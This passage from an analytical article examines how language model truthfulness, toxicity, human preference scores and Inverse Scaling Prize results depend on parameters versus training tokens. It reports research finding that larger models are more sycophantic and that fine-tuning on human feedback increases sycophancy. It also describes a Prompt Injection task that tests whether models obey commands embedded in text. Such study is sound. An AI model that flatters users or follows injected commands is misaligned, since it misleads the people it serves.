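The fall in GPT-3's share of true answers comes mostly from answers that were true but uninformative, which dropped from 22.8% of answers at 350 million parameters to 2.2% at 175 billion. Answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% to 18.2%. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied only "You smash a mirror", which counts as true, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The small models were often too vague to be wrong. The largest model gave more false answers than the smallest, 79.6% against 63.0%, so the headline result is correct, but it is weak evidence that small models knew more truths.

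Lin and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the questions explained the larger models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, such as asking about the uses of mops instead of broomsticks. On these controls, truthfulness improved with size in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Both checks support their explanation that larger models have learned popular misconceptions better, although they note that it is harder to rule out some weakness in how models handle the questions' meaning. Neither check separates the effect of parameters from that of tokens.

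### The last step in the GPT-3 trend

Truthfulness falls steeply with size among the GPT-3 models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and much more slowly above that. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of true answers fell 9 points between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, about 12 points between 1.3 and 6.7 billion, and only 2.3 points between 6.7 and 175 billion. The predicted loss also improves more slowly in the last range, but that slowdown is far too small to explain the change.

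The final drop is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the answers are treated as independent samples. Lin and colleagues estimated that people would disagree with their evaluations on 2% to 6% of questions. They considered the differences between their models too large for such disagreement to matter, which is true of the whole GPT-3 trend but not of its last step.

Between the two largest models, the truth score rose from 0.258 to 0.284 on the 380 untested questions, although a difference this small could be noise. On the other 437 questions, which Lin and colleagues had kept because the 175-billion-parameter model did not consistently answer them correctly, the score fell from about 0.22 to 0.14. The overall decline between these two models therefore comes entirely from questions chosen based on the largest model's answers. The earlier declines appear both on the full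 set and on the untested questions alone.

Several possible explanations for the flattening imply different results for a 175 billion parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Truthfulness may have been close to a floor, so more tokens would change little. The model may have been too undertrained to absorb misconceptions as thoroughly as its size allowed, so longer training would make it less truthful. Or truthfulness may have begun to recover at that scale, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling, and more tokens could raise it further. Michaelov and Bergen found that larger models lose more accuracy on the multiple-choice versions as training continues. This favours the undertraining explanation, but they found it in the Pythia family, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters.

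The choice of prompt also matters more than size. Lin and colleagues used the same question-answering prompt for every GPT model and tried others only on the largest one. A prompt that told it to avoid common myths, and to decline to comment unless certain, raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, while a prompt with conspiracy-theory answers lowered it to 12.5%. This 46-point range is nearly three times the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. The size trend was therefore measured with only one prompt, and another could have given a different slope.

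### What the other families add

The share of true answers fell with model size in all four families, which looks like strong support for a general trend. The families differ in corpus and token budget, so at least the direction of the trend doesn't depend on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The slopes vary a good deal, however. From the smallest to the largest model, the share fell by 6.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters in GPT-3, 10.0 in GPT-Neo/J, 5.5 in GPT-2 and 2.4 in UnifiedQA.

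Lin and colleagues named the training corpus of each family but did not give token counts. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) lists the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text, as the corpus for both GPT-Neo and GPT-J. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes and GPT-3 on 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). UnifiedQA's developers took T5 models pretrained on 750 gigabytes of web text and trained them further on eight question-answering datasets, according to *QAConv* (2021).

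The size of a corpus is only a rough guide to the number of training tokens, because a run can cover part of the corpus or go through it several times. At roughly four bytes per token, GPT-2's 40-gigabyte corpus is about 10 billion tokens. The 1.5 billion parameter model would therefore have trained on about seven tokens per parameter in each pass, which would put it below the compute-optimal ratio after one pass and above it after three.

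GPT-Neo/J is the family most similar to GPT-3, and Lin and colleagues used it for a further argument. They had not selected questions against these models, so a similar decline suggested that the cause was a shared tendency to imitate human errors. But the share of true answers did not fall steadily across the three GPT-Neo models tested, going from 43.6% to 37.9% and then up to 40.0%. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, which a different team built, and 13.2 of the family's 16.8 percentage points of decline come at that step. Size may well be the reason, but so may any difference in how the two teams trained their models, including the number of tokens.

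UnifiedQA is the least comparable family. It differs from the GPT models in architecture and training objective, its truthfulness rose again at the largest size, and its answers were the least informative of any family. The GPT-2 results cover only two sizes, which is enough to show whether truthfulness rises or falls between them but not the shape of the trend.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models on the multiple-choice version. One was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. Among the larger InstructGPT models, truthfulness improved with size, but slowly. A straight-line extrapolation gave a score of only 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and expected faster improvement in practice. Extending a trend in parameters alone is also odd because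 a model of that size, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would have three billionths of a token per parameter.

### Toxicity and fine-tuning

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used all eight GPT-3 sizes, but their main question was whether a small amount of further training could improve a model's behaviour. They wrote 80 questions and had answers written to match values they had defined in advance. They then fine-tuned each model on these examples, meaning they continued its training on them. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

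Each model then gave three answers to each of 40 test questions on sensitive subjects such as abuse, terrorism and discrimination. Solaiman and Dennison scored every answer with Perspective API for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult, and averaged the results. They also asked three people to rate how well each answer matched the intended values, partly because Perspective has known biases.

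The models fine-tuned on the chosen values had a lower average toxicity score than the original models at every size, and the control models were in between. Solaiman and Dennison reported that the improvement was most notable in the largest models. Human ratings of the fine-tuned models also rose with size. OpenAI announced the method in *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) and said it becomes more effective as models get larger.

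That is a trend in the effect of fine-tuning, and it gives little evidence about whether larger GPT-3 models are more toxic before fine-tuning. On that question, Solaiman and Dennison wrote only that, in the largest models, "the base model mean is highest". This could mean that the largest original model was more toxic than the smaller ones, or only that it was more toxic than its own fine-tuned versions. Their significance tests don't show which is true, because they compare versions of a model at the same size.

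The test was also small for measuring a size trend. With 120 answers per model, one answer scoring 0.9 instead of 0.1 changes the average by 0.007. All the questions targeted known weaknesses, so even a clear trend might not hold for the ordinary web text in RealToxicityPrompts. Solaiman and Dennison also listed the descriptive word that each original model most often associated with various social groups, and these lists have no clear order by size. For white people, the word was "Supremacist" at 175 billion parameters and "Supremacy" at 350 million, with unrelated words at several sizes in between.

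The finding about fine-tuning has the same limitation as the TruthfulQA result, since the 175 billion model differs from the others in both size and tokens per parameter. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the fine-tuned models were drawing on similar pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. If so, the effect should depend on how much of that text a model has learned, and training tokens should matter as well as parameters. An undertrained model may also be easier to change with a few examples. Testing either idea would require fine-tuning models of the same size pretrained on different numbers of tokens.

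Solaiman and Dennison also varied the fine-tuning by model size. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and they trained the smallest for 20 updates and the others for 40. They nevertheless suggested that their results could yield a scaling law in which models need "linearly fewer examples" as they grow exponentially. Results from their eight models can support that prediction only for larger models pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens.

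## Anthropic's assistant models: seven sizes on 400 billion tokens each

In 2021 the AI developer Anthropic trained a family of models with a design similar to GPT-3's and used them to study how to turn a language model into an assistant. Askell and colleagues trained all seven sizes on the same 400 billion tokens, in a single pass through a corpus of web text, books, Python code and smaller collections. The compute figures here are theirs and fall within 5% of 6ND.

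| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 31,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 42 million | 9,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 197 million | 2,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 810 million | 490 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2.7 billion | 150 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| 13 billion | 31 | 3.0 × 10²² |
| 52 billion | 7.7 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Only the 52 billion parameter model was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Its ratio of about 7.7 is just below the uncertain range of 8 to 51, and it is much less undertrained than the largest GPT-3 model, which had 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a 175 billion parameter model needs over 4.2 trillion tokens, or 24 per parameter. At that ratio, Anthropic's largest model would need about 1.2 trillion tokens, three times the 400 billion it was trained on.

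These parameter counts leave out the embeddings. The vocabulary has 65,536 entries, and if each model stores one vector per entry, the embeddings add about 34 million parameters to the smallest model but only 1% to the largest. The "13 million" model would then have about 46 million parameters. Every plot in the paper therefore spaces the small models farther apart than the full counts would, which makes the slopes there look shallower.

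### The prompt and its distilled copy

Most of the experiments test a 4,600-word prompt, written by two of the researchers, that the model reads before each input. It consists of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate.

The model has the same weights with and without this prompt, so the finding that the prompt lowers toxicity at 52 billion parameters doesn't depend on how the family was scaled. The paper's main claim, that the benefits of simple interventions increase with model size, does depend on the scaling, like any size trend measured at a fixed number of training tokens.

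Askell and colleagues also built the prompt into the models by context distillation, fine-tuning each model to predict, without the prompt, what a prompted model would predict. They took the target predictions for every size from the 52-billion-parameter model. The small distilled models therefore learned from a much larger one, which probably makes the distilled models more alike than their sizes suggest. A trend across them partly reflects how well models of each size reproduce the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions.

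### Helpful, honest and harmless answers

For the main test, the researchers wrote about 200 pairs of responses, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. A model scores a point when the question raises the probability of the better response more than that of the worse one. The researchers used this increase because raw probabilities are hard to compare when responses differ in length.

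Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, and the prompt raised the scores and increased the gain from size. Askell and colleagues did not try to separate alignment from capability, so part of that gain probably reflects general skill. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models make things up in conversation. They thought the honesty items correlated most with capability.

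A score of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points with 200 pairs and about 6 with 50, which is a lot of noise when estimating a slope within one category. The comparison with and without the prompt is less noisy than these figures imply, because both conditions use the same pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites a mean human score of 75% on the benchmark.

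On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, context distillation slightly improved the largest models, and Askell and colleagues concluded that it seemingly made larger models more accurate than smaller ones. The shared teacher complicates that conclusion, as does the format, since the distilled models received each question as a dialogue and the plain models received a bare question and answer. Prompting with TruthfulQA examples helped much more than the researchers' own prompt did, which they took as a sign that the benchmark is not in itself a hard alignment problem.

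### Toxicity with and without the prompt

Askell and colleagues tested each model on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the continuations with an open-source classifier whose scores correlated at 0.83 with Perspective's. They averaged the scores over all continuations instead of taking the highest score for each opening.

Without the prompt, average toxicity rose with every increase in size, on both sets of openings. Most continuations scored either very low or very high, and larger models produced more of the high-scoring ones. The usual measures changed less smoothly with size, so the clean trend depends partly on using the average.

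The prompt lowered toxicity on non-toxic openings. On toxic openings, its effect grew with model size and became large at 13 billion parameters. That model had 31 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of tokens can't explain why the effect became large there. On the highest-score measure, the prompt helped only the larger models on toxic openings and made the smaller ones worse.

Some of this may come from the models following instructions. In the prompted condition, the researchers placed each opening inside a request to complete the sentence with something non-toxic, so the test measures the combined effect of the 14 conversations and an explicit request. They also had to stop the models from writing the user's next message, because those generated replies, typically a thank-you, lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did.

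### Where the prompt costs something

Askell and colleagues trained the models on a further 100 billion tokens of Python and tested them on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs. The smaller models solved fewer problems with the assistant prompt than without it, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models solved more. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size.

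Bai and colleagues, who used the same seven sizes and 400 billion tokens, later found a similar crossover after fine-tuning with human feedback. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the two largest improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

More pretraining would probably not have fixed the small models' trouble with the prompt. By the refitted loss formula, the 2.7 billion parameter model's limited size adds about 0.25 to its loss, and its limited training adds about 0.12. Training on ten times the tokens would lower the loss by 0.07, while growing to 13 billion parameters would lower it by about 0.10. This is one of the few cases in this family where parameter count explains a result better than training tokens, though only if the harm from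 the prompt depends on the loss.

Askell and colleagues also compared preference models, which score responses and learn from pairs in which one response is better, with models of various sizes trained only to imitate good responses. The preference models did better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, and their lead tended to widen with size. The two kinds of model differed little on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. When only 500 pairs were available for the final fine-tuning, a preliminary round of training on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, helped preference models above about 1 billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

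### Why human preferences stopped rising

Contractors chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn, giving about 6,000 comparisons. Askell and colleagues converted these into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion, which is the result most relevant to the token question.

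The win rates in this table come from the paper, and the Elo gaps are calculated from them. The last column gives results from the refitted loss formula, with embeddings included in the parameter counts.

| Models compared | Larger model preferred | Elo gap | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 million and 810 million | 66% | 115 | 0.19 |
| 810 million and 2.7 billion | 60% | 70 | 0.12 |
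| 2.7 billion and 13 billion | 66% | 115 | 0.10 |
| 13 billion and 52 billion | 55% | 35 | 0.06 |

If the straight line had continued, the 52 billion parameter model would have led the 13 billion one by about 100 points and won 64% of the time, but it won 55%. Comparisons with smaller models show even less improvement from 13 billion to 52 billion. The 2.7 billion model won 34% of the time against each of the two largest models, and the 197 million model did slightly better against the 52 billion model (16%) than against the 13 billion one (13%).

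The 6,000 comparisons cover 14 pairings, or about 430 each, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.4 points per win rate. The actual error is larger, because each conversation supplied three to five comparisons. The shortfall from 64% is probably real, but the data aren't precise enough to determine whether the largest model's true win rate is 52% or 58%.

Askell and colleagues did not believe the two models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. The later project gives this some support, since Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers agreed on the better response only about 63% of the time.

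But the 2021 contractors also seemed to notice fairly subtle differences between models of the same size. They preferred the full prompt to the distilled version 54% of the time at both 13 and 52 billion parameters, and to a prompt with a single conversation 56% of the time at 13 billion and 53% at 52 billion. These margins are small and noisy, like the one in dispute. In the later project, crowdworkers clearly preferred 52-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on human feedback to the distilled model. So people could recognise answers better than those of the original 52-billion-parameter model, although that kind of fine-tuning aims at the improvements raters notice.

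The rival explanation is that the largest model, with 7.7 tokens per parameter, was not as good as its size suggests. The loss formula allows a rough estimate of this effect. Over the first three steps in the table, the models gained about 300 Elo points while their predicted loss fell by 0.41. At that rate, the last step should have added about 40 points, for a win rate of 56%. This is very close to the 55% from the contractors, so diminishing returns to size are enough to explain the head-to-head result without assuming that the raters missed anything.

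Training the 52-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would have lowered its predicted loss by another 0.035. That would have added about 25 points, raising the win rate to around 60%. The token shortage could therefore explain a good part, but not all, of the gap between the observed 55% and the 64% on the straight line.

This calculation assumes that preference follows loss, but the fit is loose. The step from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters added roughly twice as many points per unit of loss as the other steps. The calculation also predicts more improvement than the comparisons with smaller models show. Rater error could explain the remainder. One 52-billion-parameter model and one group of raters are not enough to rule out either explanation.

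Something specific to that model's training may also be the cause. In the preliminary training of preference models, the 52-billion-parameter model departed from the trend of the smaller ones, and Askell and colleagues didn't know why. They suggested too little data, a limit on how predictable the preferences were, or poorly chosen training settings as possible causes. The model still did better than the smaller ones after the final fine-tuning, so it had no general defect.

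The slope also depends on how the models generate text. In 2021 the models chose each token from the most likely candidates that together made up 95% of the probability. Bai and colleagues dropped this restriction, and their Elo scores for distilled models were closer together than the earlier scores for prompted models. They thought the sampling change was the main reason and that changes in the crowdworkers might also have contributed.

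### The same sizes on 850 billion tokens

A more direct test would be to have the same raters compare two 52-billion-parameter models trained on different numbers of tokens. If they clearly preferred the one trained on more tokens, then the original was trained on too few, and the raters could tell the difference.

Anthropic soon had such a pair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They had the same architecture and training setup as the models of Bai and colleagues, but were trained on 850 billion tokens instead of 400 billion. The largest therefore had 16 training tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio. By the refitted formula, its limited size and limited training each add 0.09 to the loss.

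The two sets together include four model sizes at two token counts each, but Kadavath and colleagues scored only the models trained on 850 billion tokens, so their paper doesn't compare the two token counts.

Some benchmarks appear in both the 2021 and 2022 studies, but with different methods. On TruthfulQA, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a list of lettered answers in 2022 and asked for a letter, and they saw no decline with size. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had instead computed the probability of each answer's full text without showing the alternatives. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training tokens, so the missing decline could come from either change, though Kadavath and colleagues connected it to the format. On HumanEval, the 2021 study used models with extra training on Python and the 2022 study used models without it. The LAMBADA setups also differ,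 and in 2021 formatting alone had changed LAMBADA scores by much more than the assistant prompt did.

The 850 billion set does provide another fixed-token sweep. Its largest model is hardly undertrained, so a token shortage at the top is less of a concern than in the 2021 results. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models were calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Larger models were also better at judging whether their own answers were correct.

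The two sets have already caused at least one mistake. An earlier version of *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gave the Anthropic models 850 billion tokens, and a later version corrected the figure to 400 billion. The error more than doubles each model's compute. This doesn't change the slope within the family, but it raises the 52-billion-parameter model from 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to about 2.6 × 10²³, close to GPT-3's largest model, and so distorts any comparison between families at equal compute. Token count also varies within the 400 billion set, because *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) scored checkpoints saved during training.

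The token budget also matters for a well-known result about sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models and found that larger ones are more sycophantic, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports another finding from the same work, that fine-tuning on human feedback increased sycophancy in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Neither account gives the number of pretraining tokens, and by the time of the tests Anthropic had models of that size at both budgets. The fine-tuning finding depends less on the token count than the size trend does, because it compares models of the same size.

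Sycophancy also rises with size outside Anthropic's models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports an increase of 19.8% between Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and a further 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. Each step multiplies the size by about eight, so the rate of increase roughly halved in the second step.

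## The Inverse Scaling Prize: compute on the horizontal axis

When every model in a family is trained on the same number of tokens, plotting results against parameters or against compute gives the same shape. The choice of axis matters when one plot combines families trained on different numbers of tokens. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, produced many such plots, with compute on the horizontal axis.

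The contest ran from June to October 2022, according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*. Participants submitted at least 300 test examples and a plot of how GPT-3 models of several sizes scored on them. The organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, then ran the tasks on other model families, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They chose 11 winners from 99 submissions, and all received third prizes of $5,000 because no task met the criteria for the larger prizes. Many tasks showed inverse scaling without showing that the failure would matter much in the real world.

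| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word, as instructed |
| Redefine | Use a new definition of a symbol or word, such as π = 462 |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" |
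| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern when told to end it unexpectedly |
| NeQA | Answer multiple-choice questions that contain an added "not" |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures and not to decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information about a question |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its expected value and not by how it turned out |
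| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after worked examples, the last of which has a different answer |

In ten of the tasks, the model picks whichever of two answers it assigns the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. Prompt Injection instead measures the loss on the correct continuation. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so mislabelled questions don't explain the declines.

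The contest's rules affected which trends it found. Participants developed their tasks on GPT-3 and could also use GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Within GPT-3 and within OPT, all model sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, and reviewers gave credit for a straight, steep decline on the public models. The contest therefore favoured tasks with a negative b, where scores fall as parameters increase at constant tokens. Because the winning tasks were selected this way, they show that such declines exist, but not how common they are.

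### Why compute and not parameters

McKenzie and colleagues tested models trained with roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs or more. They plotted training compute because they considered it a better proxy for performance than parameter count, citing Hoffmann and colleagues. They defined a larger model as one trained with more compute, whether the extra compute came from more parameters or more text. By that definition, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is larger than GPT-3, with 175 billion.

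Gopher and Chinchilla show why plotting results against compute is reasonable. Gopher is much further along a parameter axis than Chinchilla, although Chinchilla had the lower loss, while the two models are at almost the same point on a compute axis.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy. The refitted loss formula predicts a loss 0.18 above the floor for Gopher and 0.16 above it for Chinchilla. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which trained models at many ratios of tokens to parameters, likewise found that training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter uses compute less efficiently. McKenzie and colleagues warned in a footnote that comparing families by compute can be misleading, because families divide compute between parameters and tokens differently.

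The differences are large. This table combines compute figures from McKenzie and colleagues with token counts from their paper, from Hoffmann and colleagues, and from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, a Google study that added the PaLM models.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest | Compute of largest model (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 28 billion (estimate) | 226 to 19 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
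| Anthropic | 1.6 million to 52 billion | 400 billion | 250,000 to 7.7 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | 180 billion | 1,440 to 1.0 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | 300 billion | 857 to 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 44 million to 280 billion | about 300 billion | 6,800 to 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 400 million to 70 billion | about 200 billion to 1.4 trillion | 785 to 20 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
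| PaLM | 1 billion to 540 billion | 40 billion, then 780 billion | 40, 98, 13, 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Parameter counts are usually published, but compute often has to be estimated, and the estimates disagree. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that training OPT's largest model took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, based on 180 billion training tokens. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* gives 3.15 × 10²³, the same as for GPT-3. For GPT-2, McKenzie and colleagues estimated the number of training tokens by applying the tokens per gigabyte in GPT-3's corpus to GPT-2's 40 gigabytes. The result, 28 billion, is nearly three times the count for one pass at the usual four bytes per token. Such errors, like the mistaken token count for the Anthropic models, matter only when a reader compares model families.

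A trend that reverses at a certain amount of compute may also reverse at a certain parameter count. Gopher, GPT-3 and the Anthropic models fall below chance on NeQA beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs. Michaelov and Bergen describe the Gopher and Anthropic curves as flat or rising until the models reach about 7 billion parameters. Both descriptions fit, because a model trained on 300 to 400 billion tokens reaches 10²² FLOPs at about 4 to 6 billion parameters. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model used 3.7 × 10²² FLOPs and scored 46.3%, close to chance. That fits the parameter description slightly better, but it is one model trained on a different corpus.

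Later models have made the problem worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND formula, it used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which puts it to the right of Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters.

### Gopher and Chinchilla task by task

Gopher and Chinchilla offer the best test of the compute axis in the contest, because DeepMind built both and their largest models used similar amounts of compute. But the Chinchilla family isn't a compute-optimal sweep. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reports that its models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters were each trained on 314 billion tokens, and the 7-billion model on 199 billion. Training tokens increase with size only in the last step, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

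The families therefore differ mainly in the last step, up to their largest models. Gopher's last step multiplies parameters by about 40 and keeps tokens nearly constant, so it measures b. Chinchilla's multiplies parameters by 10 and tokens by about 7, so it measures something close to b + c.

The two families show the same trend on seven tasks. Both get worse on Memo Trap, Redefine, Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown, with a steep drop in accuracy at the largest size in each family. Both also get worse on Prompt Injection beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs, and both end at zero on Pattern Match Suppression. These shared declines are unlikely to result only from Gopher having too few training tokens. The evidence is weaker on Modus Tollens and Pattern Match Suppression, because accuracy near zero leaves no room for the families to differ.

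On Sig Figs, Chinchilla stays near chance while Gopher falls well below it, because the larger Gopher models consistently choose the number rounded to decimal places. Models from the two families can therefore score differently at nearly equal compute, so a single curve against compute can't describe both.

The other model families don't support attributing Chinchilla's near-chance accuracy to its extra tokens. OPT also stays near chance, although its largest model trained on only about one token per parameter. GPT-3 has the same number of parameters and trained on more tokens, but falls well below chance. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model is close to Chinchilla in size and trained on 780 billion tokens, yet it scores 26.8%. Tokens alone could explain these results only if accuracy fell and then recovered as tokens increased, with the recovery between 780 billion and 1.4 trillion. A difference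 in the training text, such as how often it contains rounding exercises, is a simpler explanation, though nobody has tested it on these models.

Resisting Correction also separates the two families, but the comparison is less direct because their models cover different ranges of size. Both show signs of U-shaped scaling, and Chinchilla is the only family whose largest model beats its smallest. But Chinchilla's smallest model has 400 million parameters, while Gopher's has 44 million. Very small models do well on this task because they haven't learned which wording is more usual, so Gopher may simply start from a higher score.

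On NeQA and Repetitive Algebra, McKenzie and colleagues list Gopher among the model families whose performance declines and don't mention Chinchilla. Their lists may not be exhaustive, so these two tasks add little evidence. Results on Repetitive Algebra are also mixed. GPT-3 and the Anthropic models get worse with size, PaLM improves, and OPT mostly recovers or improves. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the families' training text may differ in how much it rewards copying the most recent answer.

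### Fifteen checkpoints of the Anthropic models

McKenzie and colleagues also varied training tokens while holding model size constant, which a comparison between finished models can't do. They scored Anthropic models of eight sizes, the seven from the 2021 work plus one with 1.6 million parameters, at 15 checkpoints. The first checkpoint came after 33.6 million tokens, and the token count doubled at each later one except the last, which came at the end of training, at 400 billion. This is a crossed design, with every size scored at every token count, and all the models share a corpus and a scoring method.

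| Task | Smaller models, as tokens increase | Larger models, as tokens increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Worse | Worse |
| NeQA | Worse | Worse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Worse | Worse |
| Sig Figs | No decline reported | Worse |
| Into the Unknown | Mostly flat, some improvement at middle sizes | Worse |
| Redefine | Better | Better, then worse |
| Memo Trap | Better | Better, then worse |
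| Repetitive Algebra | Better | Better, then worse |
| Prompt Injection | Better | Better, then worse |
| Resisting Correction | Worse, then better | In the largest model, worse, better, then worse again |
| Modus Tollens | Reverses several times | Reverses several times |

For Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression, training on more tokens lowered accuracy at every model size. Larger finished models also did worse on these tasks, so b and c are both negative, and more compute tends to lower accuracy however it is used. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the change in accuracy, though not necessarily to its amount.

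On Redefine, Memo Trap and Repetitive Algebra, the larger of the finished Anthropic models do worse, but small models improve as they train on more tokens. As in the invented example, b and c have opposite signs, but here more tokens help and more parameters hurt. Doubling a small model's compute could raise or lower its score, depending on whether the developer doubled the training tokens or the parameters.

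These results also complicate McKenzie and colleagues' explanation for Redefine and Memo Trap, which is that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. If that reliance grew steadily with training, more text should make every model worse. The small models' improvement suggests that they are still learning to do the task, and the reversal in larger models suggests that memorised text starts to override the prompt only later. The checkpoint results fit this account but don't test it separately.

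Pattern Match Suppression is the clearest example of why tokens need their own axis. Accuracy dropped sharply at around 1 billion tokens in every model except the smallest, which dropped later. After 1 billion tokens, the 13-million-parameter model has used about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and the 52-billion-parameter model about 3 × 10²⁰, roughly 4,000 times as many. The drops therefore come at nearly the same point on a token axis but far apart on a compute axis.

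McKenzie and colleagues describe the direction of each trend but don't estimate its slope, and the earliest checkpoints come from models that have barely begun to learn language. Hoffmann and colleagues' caution about checkpoints also applies here. The largest model's training ends at 7.7 tokens per parameter, so its checkpoints can't show how it would behave if trained on a compute-optimal number of tokens, though the 13-billion-parameter model passes 20 tokens per parameter before its run ends. Michaelov and Bergen later ran ten of these tasks on Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and estimated the effects of model size and training tokens statistically.

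### PaLM and U-shaped scaling

The PaLM study tested whether the declines continue at larger scale. It used the contest's prompts and scoring on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of Gopher or Chinchilla. The scores here are percentages, except for Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, so lower is better.

| | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Label in the paper |
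|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 780 billion | 780 billion | 780 billion | |
| Compute (FLOPs) | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
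| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

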